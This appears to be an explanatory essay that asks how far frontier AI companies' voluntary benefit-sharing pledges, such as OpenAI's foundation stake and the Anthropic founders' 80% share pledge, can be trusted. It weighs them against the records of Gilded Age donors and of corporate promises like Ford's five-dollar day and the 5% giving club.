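# How far voluntary benefit-sharing pledges by frontier AI companies can be trusted to hold

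## What have AI companies promised to share, and how can we tell whether a promise was kept?

A benefit-sharing pledge is a voluntary promise by a company or its owners to pass part of the gains from artificial intelligence to people outside the company. Some frontier AI companies, those that develop the most capable general AI models, have made such pledges, and so have some of their founders. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and later promised to limit what its investors could earn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has assigned some of its own shares to public causes. The pledges vary a good deal in size, legal form, and who could object if they went unpaid.

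Until recently the sums were mostly hypothetical. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). OpenAI's reported valuation that month was $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States, based on a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quoted. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in all of 2025. Most of the AI wealth is still in shares, though, and has not yet been spent.

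### The kinds of pledge

A profit cap limits what investors may receive and sends anything above the limit to a stated purpose. In 2019 OpenAI capped the returns of its first-round investors at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that stake.

A foundation shareholding gives a charity part ownership of the company. OpenAI adopted this model in its October 2025 recapitalization, which replaced its capped structure with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone. The foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or collect dividends before it can make grants on that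 scale.

The windfall clause remains a proposal. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested that AI companies commit to donating part of any extremely large profits they earn, and that they do so well before any of them is close to earning such profits.

Founders can also promise their own wealth. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged 80% of their personal shares to philanthropy, and the company itself owes none of this money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

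Finally, companies promise help in kind, such as free training or paying the extra electricity costs that a data center causes for its neighbors. Canelakes's examples include Claude Corps, a fellowship to which Anthropic committed $150 million in June 2026. It places people early in their careers in nonprofits, where they help the staff use AI. Pledges like this are hard to value because the giver may profit too, since a nonprofit that learns to work with Claude may become a customer. Anthropic acknowledges a similar overlap in its discounts for nonprofits, which *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists among activities that have both public and commercial value.

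### Shareholders, directors and charities

A shareholder owns part of a company, is entitled to part of whatever it pays out, and can usually vote to elect the directors, who oversee the managers. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives as a reason boards tend to put shareholders' financial interests first.

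Directors must act in the best interests of the corporation, but that does not rule out generosity. Under the business judgment rule, American courts defer heavily to management's view of what is good for the company, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite cases in which judges upheld charitable gifts on the theory that they benefited the company. Presumably the same deference would usually protect a board that decided to give less, unless the company had bound itself by contract.

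A charitable foundation has no shareholders. It holds assets for stated charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can step in if it strays from them. OpenAI's recapitalization shows that this power has some effect. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to keep charitable assets devoted to their intended purpose.

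A public benefit corporation falls between the two, though it is closer to the ordinary company. It has shareholders and seeks profit, but its directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things they must weigh: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation.

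No figure defines that balance between profit and public benefit, so a board could satisfy it by paying for safety research inside the company and donating nothing. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the public benefit corporation as a form that allows directors to pursue both. The public gets little beyond that permission. (Anthropic has added a trust of financially disinterested people who can elect most of its board, but the trust is Anthropic's own design, not part of the form.) Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* rated Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation as more important than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That may be right for the company's general conduct, but a foundation seems more important for sharing money because it can hold shares, while being named in a corporate charter gives the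 public no ownership.

### The principal pledges in December 2026

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) forecasts that the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organizations. The table lists the main pledges of the two companies and their founders. A donor-advised fund, a term used in the table, is an account at a charity. The donor gives money or shares now and recommends later which organizations should receive them.

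| Who promised | What | To whom | When due | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26% of the company at October 2025, plus a warrant for more shares | OpenAI Foundation | Stake already issued; warrant depends on a valuation milestone | Shares and share rights held by a nonprofit |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Health and curing diseases; technical work on resilience to AI | No date | Public commitment by a nonprofit |
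| Anthropic | 5% of its shares, with 2% more possible for each 50% rise in value | Public causes not yet chosen | Shares contributed; no timetable for paying out | Company-owned fund; additions at the board's discretion |
| Anthropic | One or three shares for every share an employee pledges | Charities, in some cases through donor-advised funds | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the IPO | Written plan filed with the securities regulator |
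| Anthropic's seven cofounders | 80% of their personal shares | Philanthropic causes not yet chosen | No date; shares locked for up to 365 days | Voluntary, revocable statement of intent |
| Anthropic | $50 million | San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits | Through 2027 | Pledge to a donor-advised fund |

Only the smallest of these has a calendar date for giving. The founders' pledge, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, is larger than Anthropic's fund, worth about $74 billion a few days later, but it is also the weakest legally. Anthropic has made further cash commitments, including $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labor market. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes rightly counts that donation as policy spending rather than charity.

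### Four checks

A headline figure is a poor guide to whether a company has kept its promise, so readers need to check the amount, the date, the beneficiary and who controls the money.

The amount has to be measured in the unit of the original promise, such as shares or dollars. TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Two trading days later, the price was $87.64 and the same shares were worth roughly $144 billion, although no one had broken a promise. A founder who promised 80% of her shares keeps her promise by giving 80% of them, whatever they are worth, but a company that promised $10 billion still owes $10 billion after a crash.

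It is hard to say when a pledge has been fulfilled because giving happens in stages. A donor announces a gift, then moves shares into a vehicle such as a donor-advised fund, and later, perhaps much later, a working charity receives cash. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so a founder could give away every promised share on schedule while the charities waited for years. An undated pledge is even harder to judge because it has no deadline to miss. Fortune (2026) noted that the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment came without a time frame.

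A pledge is easier to check if it names a specific beneficiary, because almost any spending will fit a broad enough description. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* at least names two areas for the $25 billion, while Anthropic has said only that its fund might make large donations to nonprofits or distribute money directly to specific populations.

The test for control is whether anyone independent of the giver can decide where the money goes. Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose that form over a charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving, which is reasonable, particularly if it wants to pay displaced workers directly. But so far the shares have moved only from Anthropic to a fund it owns.

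### Four verdicts

With the checks done, a pledge falls under one of four verdicts.

- Kept: the promised amount has gone to the promised beneficiary, on time and under the promised control.
- Diluted: the pledge still stands, but someone has cut its amount, pushed back its date, changed its beneficiary or reduced the independence of those who control the money.
- Abandoned: the giver has withdrawn the pledge, or has let the date pass without paying and without offering a new one.
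- Not yet due: the date or triggering event has not arrived.

In finance, a shareholding is "diluted" when the company issues new shares and each old share becomes a smaller fraction of the company. This does not by itself dilute a pledge, unless the promise was to maintain a fixed percentage. An undated pledge could keep the last verdict indefinitely, so the pace of payment is better evidence for such pledges.

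A company can weaken a promise without changing the total it pledged. Suppose a fictional company, Halden, promises $10 billion, paid at $1 billion a year for ten years, to an independent foundation that retrains workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Before the first payment, profits fall and a new chief executive takes over. Halden says it remains fully committed to the $10 billion, but it will now pay $400 million a year for 25 years into a fund whose board it appoints. The fund may also support "AI education", including courses on Halden's own products.

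The total is still $10 billion, but money that arrives later is worth less. At an interest rate of 5%, a year before payments began, the first schedule was worth about $7.7 billion. The second is worth about $5.6 billion, a loss of more than a quarter. Some of the remaining money may go to Halden's future customers instead of displaced workers, and the people choosing between them now owe their seats to Halden. Halden could still truthfully repeat the original number in a press release, even though the pledge is weaker on date, beneficiary and control.

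The verdict depends on what Halden did compared with what it promised, not on its motives. Halden might have had decent reasons for the delay, perhaps because the foundation could not sensibly spend $1 billion a year. The change of date alone would not count as dilution if the foundation had asked for the slower schedule and Halden had added interest to make up for the delay.

### Cheap to make, expensive to keep

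Halden reversed its position in a bad year, but success can make a promise just as hard to keep. A company usually pledges to share gains when they are distant and unlikely, but has to hand them over once they are real.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that, as of 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion in profit from AI in 2060. Under their proposed schedule, it would then owe about $488 billion a year. Discounting that at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the expected cost at signing at about $650 million. That is 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave that year. A board could defend such a promise when it signed, but a later board would owe hundreds of times that amount every year. The same is true if the expected cost is nearer $1 billion, which is what a plain calculation on the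 same assumptions gives when payments continue forever from 2060.

They use this gap to argue that the clause is lawful, because courts judge a corporate decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare the clause to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, a year when the company was valued at about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The grant was reasonable pay at the time. This is a persuasive defense of the promise's legality, but it gives little assurance that the company will pay. Zuckerberg held the options himself and had a strong incentive to exercise them, while the intended beneficiaries of an AI company's pledge may not know they are beneficiaries, let alone hold a contract.

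Pledging shares eases part of the difficulty, because the giver's wealth grows along with the gift. At the IPO price, Anthropic's founders could give away the full 80% and still keep about $4 billion each on average. But the sum they would give up has also grown, from about $79 billion at the last private share price, which Sataua used in October, to $112 billion at the IPO price a month later.

The people who own and run a company also change. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its IPO, and the buyers made no pledge. By the time OpenAI replaced its 2019 profit cap, it was negotiating with Microsoft, which ended up with 27% of the company. New owners have reason to interpret old promises narrowly, and new managers may not feel personally embarrassed to do so.

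Anthropic's founders are better placed than most to keep their pledge without losing their say in the company. Through a special share, they together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, although the separate trust can appoint most of the board. A founder can give away 98% of the shares he or she held at the IPO and still help decide how the special share votes. This removes one common reason for a founder to hold on to stock.

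## Did the great donors of the Gilded Age do what they said they would?

Anthropic's founders made their pledge too recently for anyone to know whether they will keep it, but the record is complete for the industrialists of America's Gilded Age, the decades of fast growth and huge new fortunes after the Civil War. Andrew Carnegie, John D. Rockefeller and Julius Rosenwald largely gave what they promised, although Rockefeller dropped an offer of public control. George Pullman, who housed his workers in a town his company owned, kept control of the benefits, and they shrank in the first bad year.

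### Carnegie's rule

Carnegie, who made his fortune in steel, published the essay "Wealth" in the North American Review in June 1889 and a sequel that December. *The Gospel of Wealth* (2017) reprints both. Carnegie thought a rich man could leave his surplus to his family, leave it to the public when he died, or spend it on the public while he lived. He rejected the first option because he believed large inheritances usually harmed the heirs.

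Carnegie's objections to charitable bequests were more practical. He argued that courts and executors often thwart a dead donor's wishes, that the donor can't use the skill that made the money to direct how it is spent, and that he deserves little thanks for giving away what he could not have kept. His example was Samuel Tilden, a former governor of New York, who left $5 million for a free library in New York City and whose will set off a legal fight. Carnegie also wanted steep estate taxes, rising to at least half of a millionaire's estate, mainly to push the rich to give sooner.

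Carnegie held that the rich should live modestly, provide moderately for their dependents and treat everything else as a trust fund for the community. He declined to define "moderately" and left that to public opinion. As a pledge, this was vague about the amount and named no beneficiary, but it set a real deadline at the donor's death.

Carnegie kept his promise, even though it became many times more expensive after he made it. He was worth more than $30 million when the first essay appeared, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Beyond Charity*. His company later sold for $480 million, of which his share was roughly $225 million. Historians usually put his lifetime giving at about $350 million, or around 90% of his fortune, counting the interest earned on the sale proceeds. He still had about $30 million when he died in 1919.

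The verdict needs two qualifications. First, Carnegie decided in 1868, in his early thirties, that $50,000 a year was enough for anyone and that the rest should go to charity, but he went on accumulating wealth for three decades. Second, he met his deadline for giving the money away but left much of the spending to others after his death, which is close to what he had warned against. In 1911 he set up a permanent foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, to which he transferred about $125 million, and its trustees are still making grants.

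### Libraries and wages

Carnegie paid for more than 2,500 library buildings. In the second essay he had ranked a free library first among gifts to a community, provided the community would maintain it as it did its public schools. In practice, a town had to supply the site and promise annual tax funding equal to 10% of the grant. A town that accepted $20,000 for a building owed $2,000 a year for books, staff and repairs.

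NonProfit PRO's *Philanthropy Should Be Controversial* recounts that 20 of the 46 local governments Carnegie approached about libraries in Pennsylvania in the 1890s turned him down. His terms let him take credit for libraries whose running costs fell on local taxpayers. They also gave each town that accepted a library it owned, which neither he nor his successors could take back, and a reason to look after it.

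Critics at the time questioned how the donors had made their money. In 1892 the managers of Carnegie's steelworks at Homestead, near Pittsburgh, demanded lower pay rates and locked out the union when it refused. Henry Clay Frick, who ran the company, sent in 300 guards from the Pinkerton detective agency by river, and at least ten people died in the battle that followed. Carnegie was in Scotland but had backed Frick by letter, and the company broke the union. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch wrote that ten thousand Carnegie libraries would not make up for the harm.

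Carnegie had answered a version of this complaint three years before Homestead. He called wages the highest form of distribution, but thought that if an employer paid out a large fortune in small sums, workers would waste much of it on "the indulgence of appetite." This argument is self-serving, because it lets the employer decide how much workers go without and what they get instead. Still, Carnegie had promised to give away his surplus and never promised to limit how he earned it, so Homestead does not change the verdict on his pledge. It does show that a pledge to give can be a poor guide to whether the people who produced the wealth are better off.

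### Rockefeller's offer to Congress

Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, was richer than Carnegie and much more widely hated. In 1909 he signed a deed giving 72,569 Standard Oil shares, worth more than $50 million, to a planned Rockefeller Foundation. Its three trustees were his son, his son-in-law and Frederick Gates, a former Baptist minister who managed Rockefeller's giving. When opposition appeared, he revoked the deed, as the Rockefeller Foundation's *Democracy & Philanthropy* acknowledges, and waited for a charter, the legal act that would create the foundation as a corporation.

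Rockefeller's lawyer, Starr Murphy, saw little practical difference between a charter from Congress and one from New York State, and thought New York's would be easier to get. Gates wanted Congress anyway, partly because a public fight would make newspapers write about Rockefeller's generosity. Senator Jacob Gallinger introduced the bill on March 2, 1910, and Murphy defended it nine days later before the Senate Committee on the District of Columbia (*Hearing on the Bill S. 6888, To Incorporate the Rockefeller Foundation*, 1910).

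The first version offered the public annual reports and a clause allowing Congress to amend or repeal the charter. Edward Devine, a leading figure in organized charity, wanted more: a government voice in choosing trustees, a duty to spend each year's income, and a limited life. Murphy answered that none of this was necessary. In 1911, with the bill going nowhere, the Rockefellers conceded a good deal of it. Under the revised bill:

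- the foundation could hold no more than about $100 million;
- it had to spend all its income on its purposes;
- it had to spend all its principal after 50 years, or after 100 if Congress and two-thirds of the directors agreed;
- a majority of nine outsiders could veto any new trustee. The nine were the President, the Chief Justice, the President of the Senate, the Speaker of the House, and the presidents of Harvard, Yale, Columbia, Johns Hopkins and the University of Chicago.

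That veto was weaker than it looks. The five university presidents formed a majority by themselves, and one of them ran a university that Rockefeller had founded. The four public officials could not block anyone unless a university president joined them. The spending rules were tougher because they would have applied no matter who sat on the board.

Congress had other reasons to refuse. The government was suing to break up Standard Oil, and the Justice Department filed its main brief with the Supreme Court a week after the bill arrived. George Wickersham, the attorney general, told President Taft in February 1911 that a small group controlling the income from $100 million for such vague purposes might be "in the highest degree corrupt in its influence." Taft agreed. Senator Weldon Heyburn of Idaho thought the foundation was a device to preserve Standard Oil and avoid taxes, and the concessions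 did not change his mind. The Supreme Court ordered the company's breakup in May 1911, but the opposition did not soften.

The bill still nearly passed. The House approved it 152 to 65 in January 1913, and a Senate committee approved it 10 to 4, but the session ended before the full Senate voted. The Rockefellers turned to New York, where legislators approved a charter unanimously, according to Newsday's *Rockefeller Foundation marks 100 years*. The governor signed it on May 14, 1913.

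When the Rockefellers failed to get a federal charter, they kept none of the concessions they had offered for it. Their New York charter had no limit on the foundation's size or life, no duty to spend and no outside veto over trustees. A state could hardly have given the Chief Justice a role, but the charter could presumably have included the cap, the income rule and the 50-year limit, and the trustees could have adopted them as bylaws.

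Rockefeller kept his pledge to give the money but abandoned the one on public control, with the excuse that Congress had turned the bargain down. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913* reports that he gave $100 million within about a year of the charter and another $82.8 million in 1919. Together, the gifts were more than three times the value of the shares in the deed he revoked. He never attended a board meeting, though his son was the foundation's first president.

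Rockefeller gave the foundation a smaller share of his fortune than Carnegie gave away. He was worth roughly $1 billion in 1913, and the foundation received less than a fifth of that. Around the end of the First World War, he began passing nearly half a billion dollars to his son. He had written to Carnegie to praise his example but had not promised to follow it, so he did not break his word.

### Rosenwald's deadline

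Rosenwald built up the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck, and his shares in it were worth $150 million by 1925, according to Commentary's *What Julius Rosenwald Knew*. His best-known gifts helped build thousands of schools for Black children in the segregated South. Wooster (2006), in *The Greatest 20th-Century Donor You've Never Heard Of*, describes both this giving and his campaign against permanent foundations.

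Julius Rosenwald called perpetual foundations "perpetuities." According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, an additional gift to his own fund led to two magazine articles about them, the first in January 1929. His main objection was that donors cannot know what later generations will need. In a statement in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *J. D. B. News Letter*, he opposed injecting the fortunes of his day into the nation's affairs 500 or 1,000 years later, and compared philanthropy to the biblical manna, which melted at the end of each day. He also doubted that a perpetual fund would bring its founder the immortality he hoped for.

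Murphy had told the Senate much the same thing about the "dead hand" of past donors, but drew the opposite conclusion. He wanted to give a foundation a purpose broad enough for living trustees to reinterpret. That keeps it from funding obsolete causes, but gives trustees no reason ever to finish. Rosenwald gave his trustees the same freedom but also a deadline, and they agreed to spend both income and capital within 25 years of his death.

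The rule soon faced a hard test because the fund held only Sears stock. The share price fell about 95%, from $190 before the crash of October 1929 to $10 in June 1932, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*. Rosenwald, who had at one point suggested merging the fund with two other foundations, died in January 1932. The fund survived on its own and closed in 1948, nine years early. My Jewish Learning's *Julius Rosenwald* calls it the first foundation to deliberately spend its whole endowment.

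Rosenwald's fund met its deadline, but whether it spent the intended amount is less certain. Rosenwald had spoken of a program that would spend at least $75 million, and Sears shares worth that much at $190 would have fetched about $4 million at $10. The length of the deadline also mattered, because a short one could have forced a fund holding one company's stock to sell at the bottom, while twenty-five years gave the trustees time to wait for a recovery. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund also depend on the shares of a single company, but neither has a date by which it must finish spending.

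Wooster, who shares Rosenwald's view, argued in an earlier study for the Capital Research Center (1998) that foundations should close within 25 years of the donor's death but that governments should not require it. The Rockefeller case suggests that a donor who is left to decide may accept a time limit while he needs something and drop it afterward.

### Pullman's town

Pullman made railway sleeping cars. In the 1880s he built a town for his workers on the edge of Chicago, with brick houses, parks and a library, and his company owned all of it. At the start of the depression of 1893, the company employed 5,816 men there and paid them $305,000 a month in total, according to the Illinois State Museum's *Pullman Company's Statement*. That averages about $52 a month per man.

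Orders for new cars then collapsed, and Pullman cut wages without lowering the rents. According to a Macmillan history textbook, the company made five cuts between May and December 1893, totaling at least 28%. The federal commission that investigated the strike put the average cut at about 25% between September 1893 and May 1894, and found that the company had not cut the salaries of any officers, managers or superintendents. The Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890* reprints that finding.

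Fixed rents made the cuts worse. A worker on the average wage who paid, say, $14 a month in rent had about $38 left before the cuts. After a 25% cut he had about $25, a third less to live on. Workers who cashed their paychecks at the bank found the rent already deducted.

In *The Strike at Pullman*, the company defended itself by describing its dealings with residents as "simply and only the relations of tenant to landlord," and a landlord does not usually cut the rent because a tenant's pay has fallen. This defense is weaker because the company was also the employer that had cut the pay. The company also told the public that it had kept the shops open for the benefit of its workmen and the town's tradespeople, but the commission thought it had done so mainly for its own benefit.

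Pullman's workers joined the American Railway Union in March 1894 and went on strike on May 11. The union then boycotted trains with Pullman cars, which disrupted railways across the country until federal troops broke the strike in July. In *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission*, Pullman said he had refused arbitration on principle, whatever the sums involved, because wages were for the company to decide. He also confirmed that the company had made money over the preceding year.

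Illinois's attorney general challenged the Pullman company's ownership of its town in court. In 1898, a year after Pullman's death, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the company's charter to make and run railway cars did not allow it to own a town, and ordered it to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing. The order ended the company's power as a landlord but did not restore the lost wages or refund any rent, because the residents had no right to either.

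Pullman never promised a particular rent or wage, so strictly speaking he had no measurable pledge to break. If his offer was a town run for its workers' benefit, the fairest verdict is that he diluted it. The houses and parks were still there in 1894, but the company had made the arrangement worth less to the people living in it.

### Did handing over the assets make the difference?

One explanation for these results is that the three donors gave up assets irrevocably while they were alive, and Pullman did not. This fits most of the facts. Towns owned their Carnegie libraries, so a bad year for steel could not close them. The Rosenwald Fund survived its founder's death and the collapse of its only investment. The comparison with Tilden supports the importance of giving while alive, because a living donor can complete a transfer before heirs have any claim to contest it.

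Rockefeller's first deed is the best test of whether irrevocability matters. He had signed it, named the trustees and specified the shares, yet he took it back when political opinion turned against him. He later gave much more, so the public lost nothing, but in 1910 the public had only his intentions to rely on. Anthropic's founders can also revoke their pledge, and they have not yet placed the promised shares in any deed.

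The explanation has a limit, though. An irrevocable transfer stops a donor from changing his mind afterward, but it cannot explain why he made the transfer at all. These three are also remembered because they gave. Carnegie himself observed in 1889 that most great fortunes had gone to heirs or to bequests, so his own conduct is weak evidence of what a typical rich person would do. (The Giving Pledge, which has asked billionaires for a similar commitment since 2010, allows a better count.)

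Religion seems to have mattered most for Rockefeller. He was a devout Baptist who gave to churches and the poor from his first wages as a clerk, when he earned $3.50 a week and had no public image to repair. The Rockefeller Foundation's own history cites this early giving to reject the charge that he was buying goodwill. The foundation is not a neutral judge, but the dates support its account. Still, his faith explains his habit of giving better than it explains the timing and form of the foundation. His advisers designed it while Standard Oil was on trial, and Gates expected it to win him friends. Suspicion of his motives deepened after the Ludlow massacre of 1914, at a coal company the family controlled, and the federal Walsh Commission's inquiry.

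Carnegie also had a religious upbringing. Milestone Documents' *Andrew Carnegie* connects it to his sense of duty to the less fortunate, but he also openly staked his reputation on giving. He wrote that the man who died with millions he could have given away "dies disgraced," and after publishing that he could not quietly keep the money. Newspapers compared Rockefeller's giving unfavorably with Carnegie's, which must have added to the pressure on Rockefeller.

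Tax savings explain little of the Gilded Age donors' giving. The United States had no permanent federal income tax until 1913, no modern federal estate tax until 1916 and no income tax deduction for charitable gifts until 1917. A few states taxed inheritances, including Pennsylvania, at a rate of 10 percent. Carnegie and Rockefeller therefore bore nearly the whole cost of their early gifts, so those gifts are better evidence of commitment than a modern donation that also lowers the giver's tax bill.

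Fear of politics had the most visible effect on the terms of a gift. The Rockefellers offered limits on their foundation while they needed Congress and dropped them once they no longer did. OpenAI also needed something from California's attorney general when it made concessions to him in 2025, but his office put those concessions into a written agreement before the recapitalization went ahead.

### A personal fortune and a company

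Carnegie, Rockefeller and Rosenwald gave away their own property, so none of them needed a shareholder vote or had to show that the gifts were good for a business. Carnegie had also sold his company for bonds before he made most of his gifts, so his giving didn't put his control of the firm or its share price at risk. The closest modern match is a founder's personal pledge, but even that comparison makes today's pledges look more secure than they are, because Anthropic's founders still hold most of their wealth in a company they run.

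How donors used their personal fortunes is a poor guide to what a company will do, because companies change owners and managers. Rosenwald could commit all the shares he gave his fund, but he could not commit Sears itself. A sense of religious duty does not pass from one board to the next, and a company does not expect to die, so it has no natural deadline for giving its money away.

Pullman's Palace Car Company is the only one of the four cases in which the benefits came from a business with outside stockholders, and it had the worst outcome. The company kept paying dividends through the depression while its workers' pay fell, and nothing in the arrangement required it to do otherwise. One company town cannot establish a rule, though, and George Pullman was unusually stubborn even by the standards of his time.

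## What happened to companies' own promises when profits fell or owners changed?

By the 1920s, several hundred large American employers were offering their workers pensions, shares in the profits or help with buying a house. Most of them cut back these benefits in the Depression. Later corporate promises have a more mixed record. Target and its predecessors have given away about 5% of profits for eighty years, and Merck has given away a medicine since 1987 although nobody could force it to. Ben & Jerry's has lost much of its independence despite having a contract to protect its social mission.

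### Ford's five dollars

On January 5, 1914, the Ford Motor Company announced that it would pay its workers five dollars a day, about twice what they had been earning. The headlines left out the terms. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (The Henry Ford, 2014) explains that the extra money was a share of profits, not a raise. A man on $2.30 a day kept that wage and received another $2.70 only if he stayed away from alcohol, kept a clean home, saved regularly, took in no boarders and did not abuse his family. Inspectors from Ford's Sociological Department visited workers at home and, if they found a problem, withheld the full bonus until it was corrected. Women did not qualify until October 1916, according to EBSCO.

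Ford had good business reasons to pay. Assembly-line work was so monotonous that annual turnover had reached 370%, which meant hiring nearly four people a year for each job. The workforce became more stable after the announcement, and profits doubled between 1914 and 1916.

Ford kept this promise on its own terms. The conditions were intrusive, but they applied from the start and nearly 90% of applicants got the bonus, so they don't count as dilution. The promise was in dollars, though, and prices rose by roughly 70% over the next five years. By 1919 five dollars bought less than three had in 1914, and the increase to six dollars that year made up only part of the loss. (Ford's shareholders were also unhappy, and the Dodge brothers won a court order for a large dividend in 1919.)

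Ford's promise was easy to keep in the early years because the bonus helped the business. But the company had promised only a rate of pay, not continued employment, and it cut its workforce by 72% in three years when car sales collapsed after 1929.

### Welfare capitalism before and after 1929

Historians call the benefits that employers gave workers voluntarily, on top of wages, "welfare capitalism". In the 1920s these included pensions, life insurance, paid vacations, profit sharing, company shares on easy terms and housing loans. Moriguchi (2003), in *Implicit Contracts, the Great Depression, and Institutional Change*, estimated that employers with comprehensive programs employed roughly 15 to 20% of American production workers. In surveys, the cost was usually about 2% of payroll, although a company that adopted all fourteen programs she priced would have spent about 12%.

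Workers had no legal right to these benefits. International Harvester's pension plan stated that it "shall not be held as creating a contract." When workers at various companies sued over pensions and profit shares, courts consistently treated the benefits as gifts that the employer could withdraw.

Moriguchi uses a simple model to explain why employers paid anyway. A company keeps an unenforceable promise as long as breaking it would save less than the present value of what the company would lose later, when workers stop trusting it, put in less effort or join a union. Suppose that breaking a promise saves $100 million now and costs $15 million a year in lost cooperation. At a discount rate of 10%, the future losses have a present value of $150 million, so the company keeps the promise. If a slump creates a serious risk of bankruptcy and the company discounts the future at 30%, the same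 losses are worth only $50 million, and the company is better off breaking the promise even if the people running it have the same character as before.

For about two years, many employers tried to keep their promises by shortening hours instead of dismissing people, and International Harvester made goods it could not yet sell in order to create work. The big wage cuts came in the fall of 1931, and by 1933 most of the leading companies had broken their promises.

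A survey of 233 establishments in 1934 recorded which programs had ended:

| Program | Share discontinued |
|---|---|
| Employee stock ownership | 52% |
| Paid vacations for wage earners | 43% |
| Profit sharing | 35% |
| Home purchase plans | 24% |
| Pensions | 6.8% |
| Group life insurance | 1.2% |

Moriguchi gives reasons to doubt that pensions were as safe as this table suggests. The survey covered mostly very large plants and missed plans that employers had cut or suspended without ending them. A separate study found that by 1932 companies had stopped or suspended 10% of pension plans and reduced the benefits in another 10%. Layoffs did more damage. General Electric and Bethlehem Steel each cut their workforce by half, and a worker laid off for longer than a set period, usually six or twelve months, lost his record of service and the benefits that came with it, even if the pension plan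 stayed open.

Employers also ended 43% of the paid vacation plans for wage earners but only 8.5% of those for salaried staff. Overall, they diluted most of welfare capitalism and abandoned a good part of it, with some exceptions. Kodak, for example, kept its profit-sharing plan because its managers feared that workers would feel the company had "reneged on a deal."

Large employers in Japan had copied many of the American programs, and about the same proportion of workers had them. Industrial production fell by less than 10% there, against about 50% in the United States, and most of the leading Japanese companies kept their promises. The average payoff for dismissed workers who received one rose from 41 days' wages in 1929 to more than 182 in 1931. This suggests the depth of the slump mattered more than the sincerity of American employers, although Japan differed in other ways too. Japanese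 companies also limited the cost by hiring more temporary workers, to whom they promised much less.

American welfare capitalism came back after the Second World War. The Encyclopedia of Chicago says that Rosenwald's old company, Sears, led the revival with a program built around profit sharing and stock ownership. By then many blue-collar workers had unions and enforceable contracts, so they no longer had to rely on an employer's goodwill.

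### The 5 percent club

In 1946 Dayton's, a family department store company in Minneapolis, began giving 5% of its pre-tax profit to charity every year. Five percent was the most a company could deduct from its taxable income at the time, so the government in effect paid almost half. Kenneth Dayton, one of the brothers who ran the company, defended the rule to Kansas City executives. The rule was never permanent, because a committee of the board decided every year whether 5% was still appropriate (Dayton, 1979, *The Case For Corporate Philanthropy*).

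Dayton's company and 22 others founded the Five Percent Club in 1976. It had 33 members the next year and 45 by the end of 1979, including Minnesota's two largest banks, its newspaper company and Carlson Companies. General Mills and Toro gave at least 2% but less than 5%.

The club still exists as the Minnesota Keystone Program, and the Minneapolis Regional Chamber's *Foundation Programs & Events* lists 2% of pre-tax earnings as the minimum contribution for membership. The Star Tribune reported that about 200 companies belong and about 100 of them give 5% or more. More companies therefore meet the original 5% standard now than in 1979, although the program counts donated goods and employees' volunteer time as well as cash. The club probably grew because it lowered its minimum. It is unclear from these totals how many of the original 23 companies still give 5%.

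Dayton's own record is easier to follow. The company merged with a Detroit retailer to become Dayton Hudson and renamed itself Target in 2000. An outside source, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Top 20 Corporations, Ranked by Giving* (1999), lists Dayton Hudson as giving 5.4% of the previous year's pre-tax profit in 1997, 4.9% in 1998 and 4.7% in 1999. These shares are close to the rule and unusually steady. In the same ranking, the insurer Nationwide went from 8.6% to 1.5% to 3.8%.

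The rule also survived after the family left. The last Dayton brothers retired in 1983, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Dayton's*, and in 1987 the company fought off an unwanted bid from the Dart Group with the help of a law that Minnesota's legislature passed in a special session. Legislators probably would not have acted so quickly for a company that had done nothing for the state.

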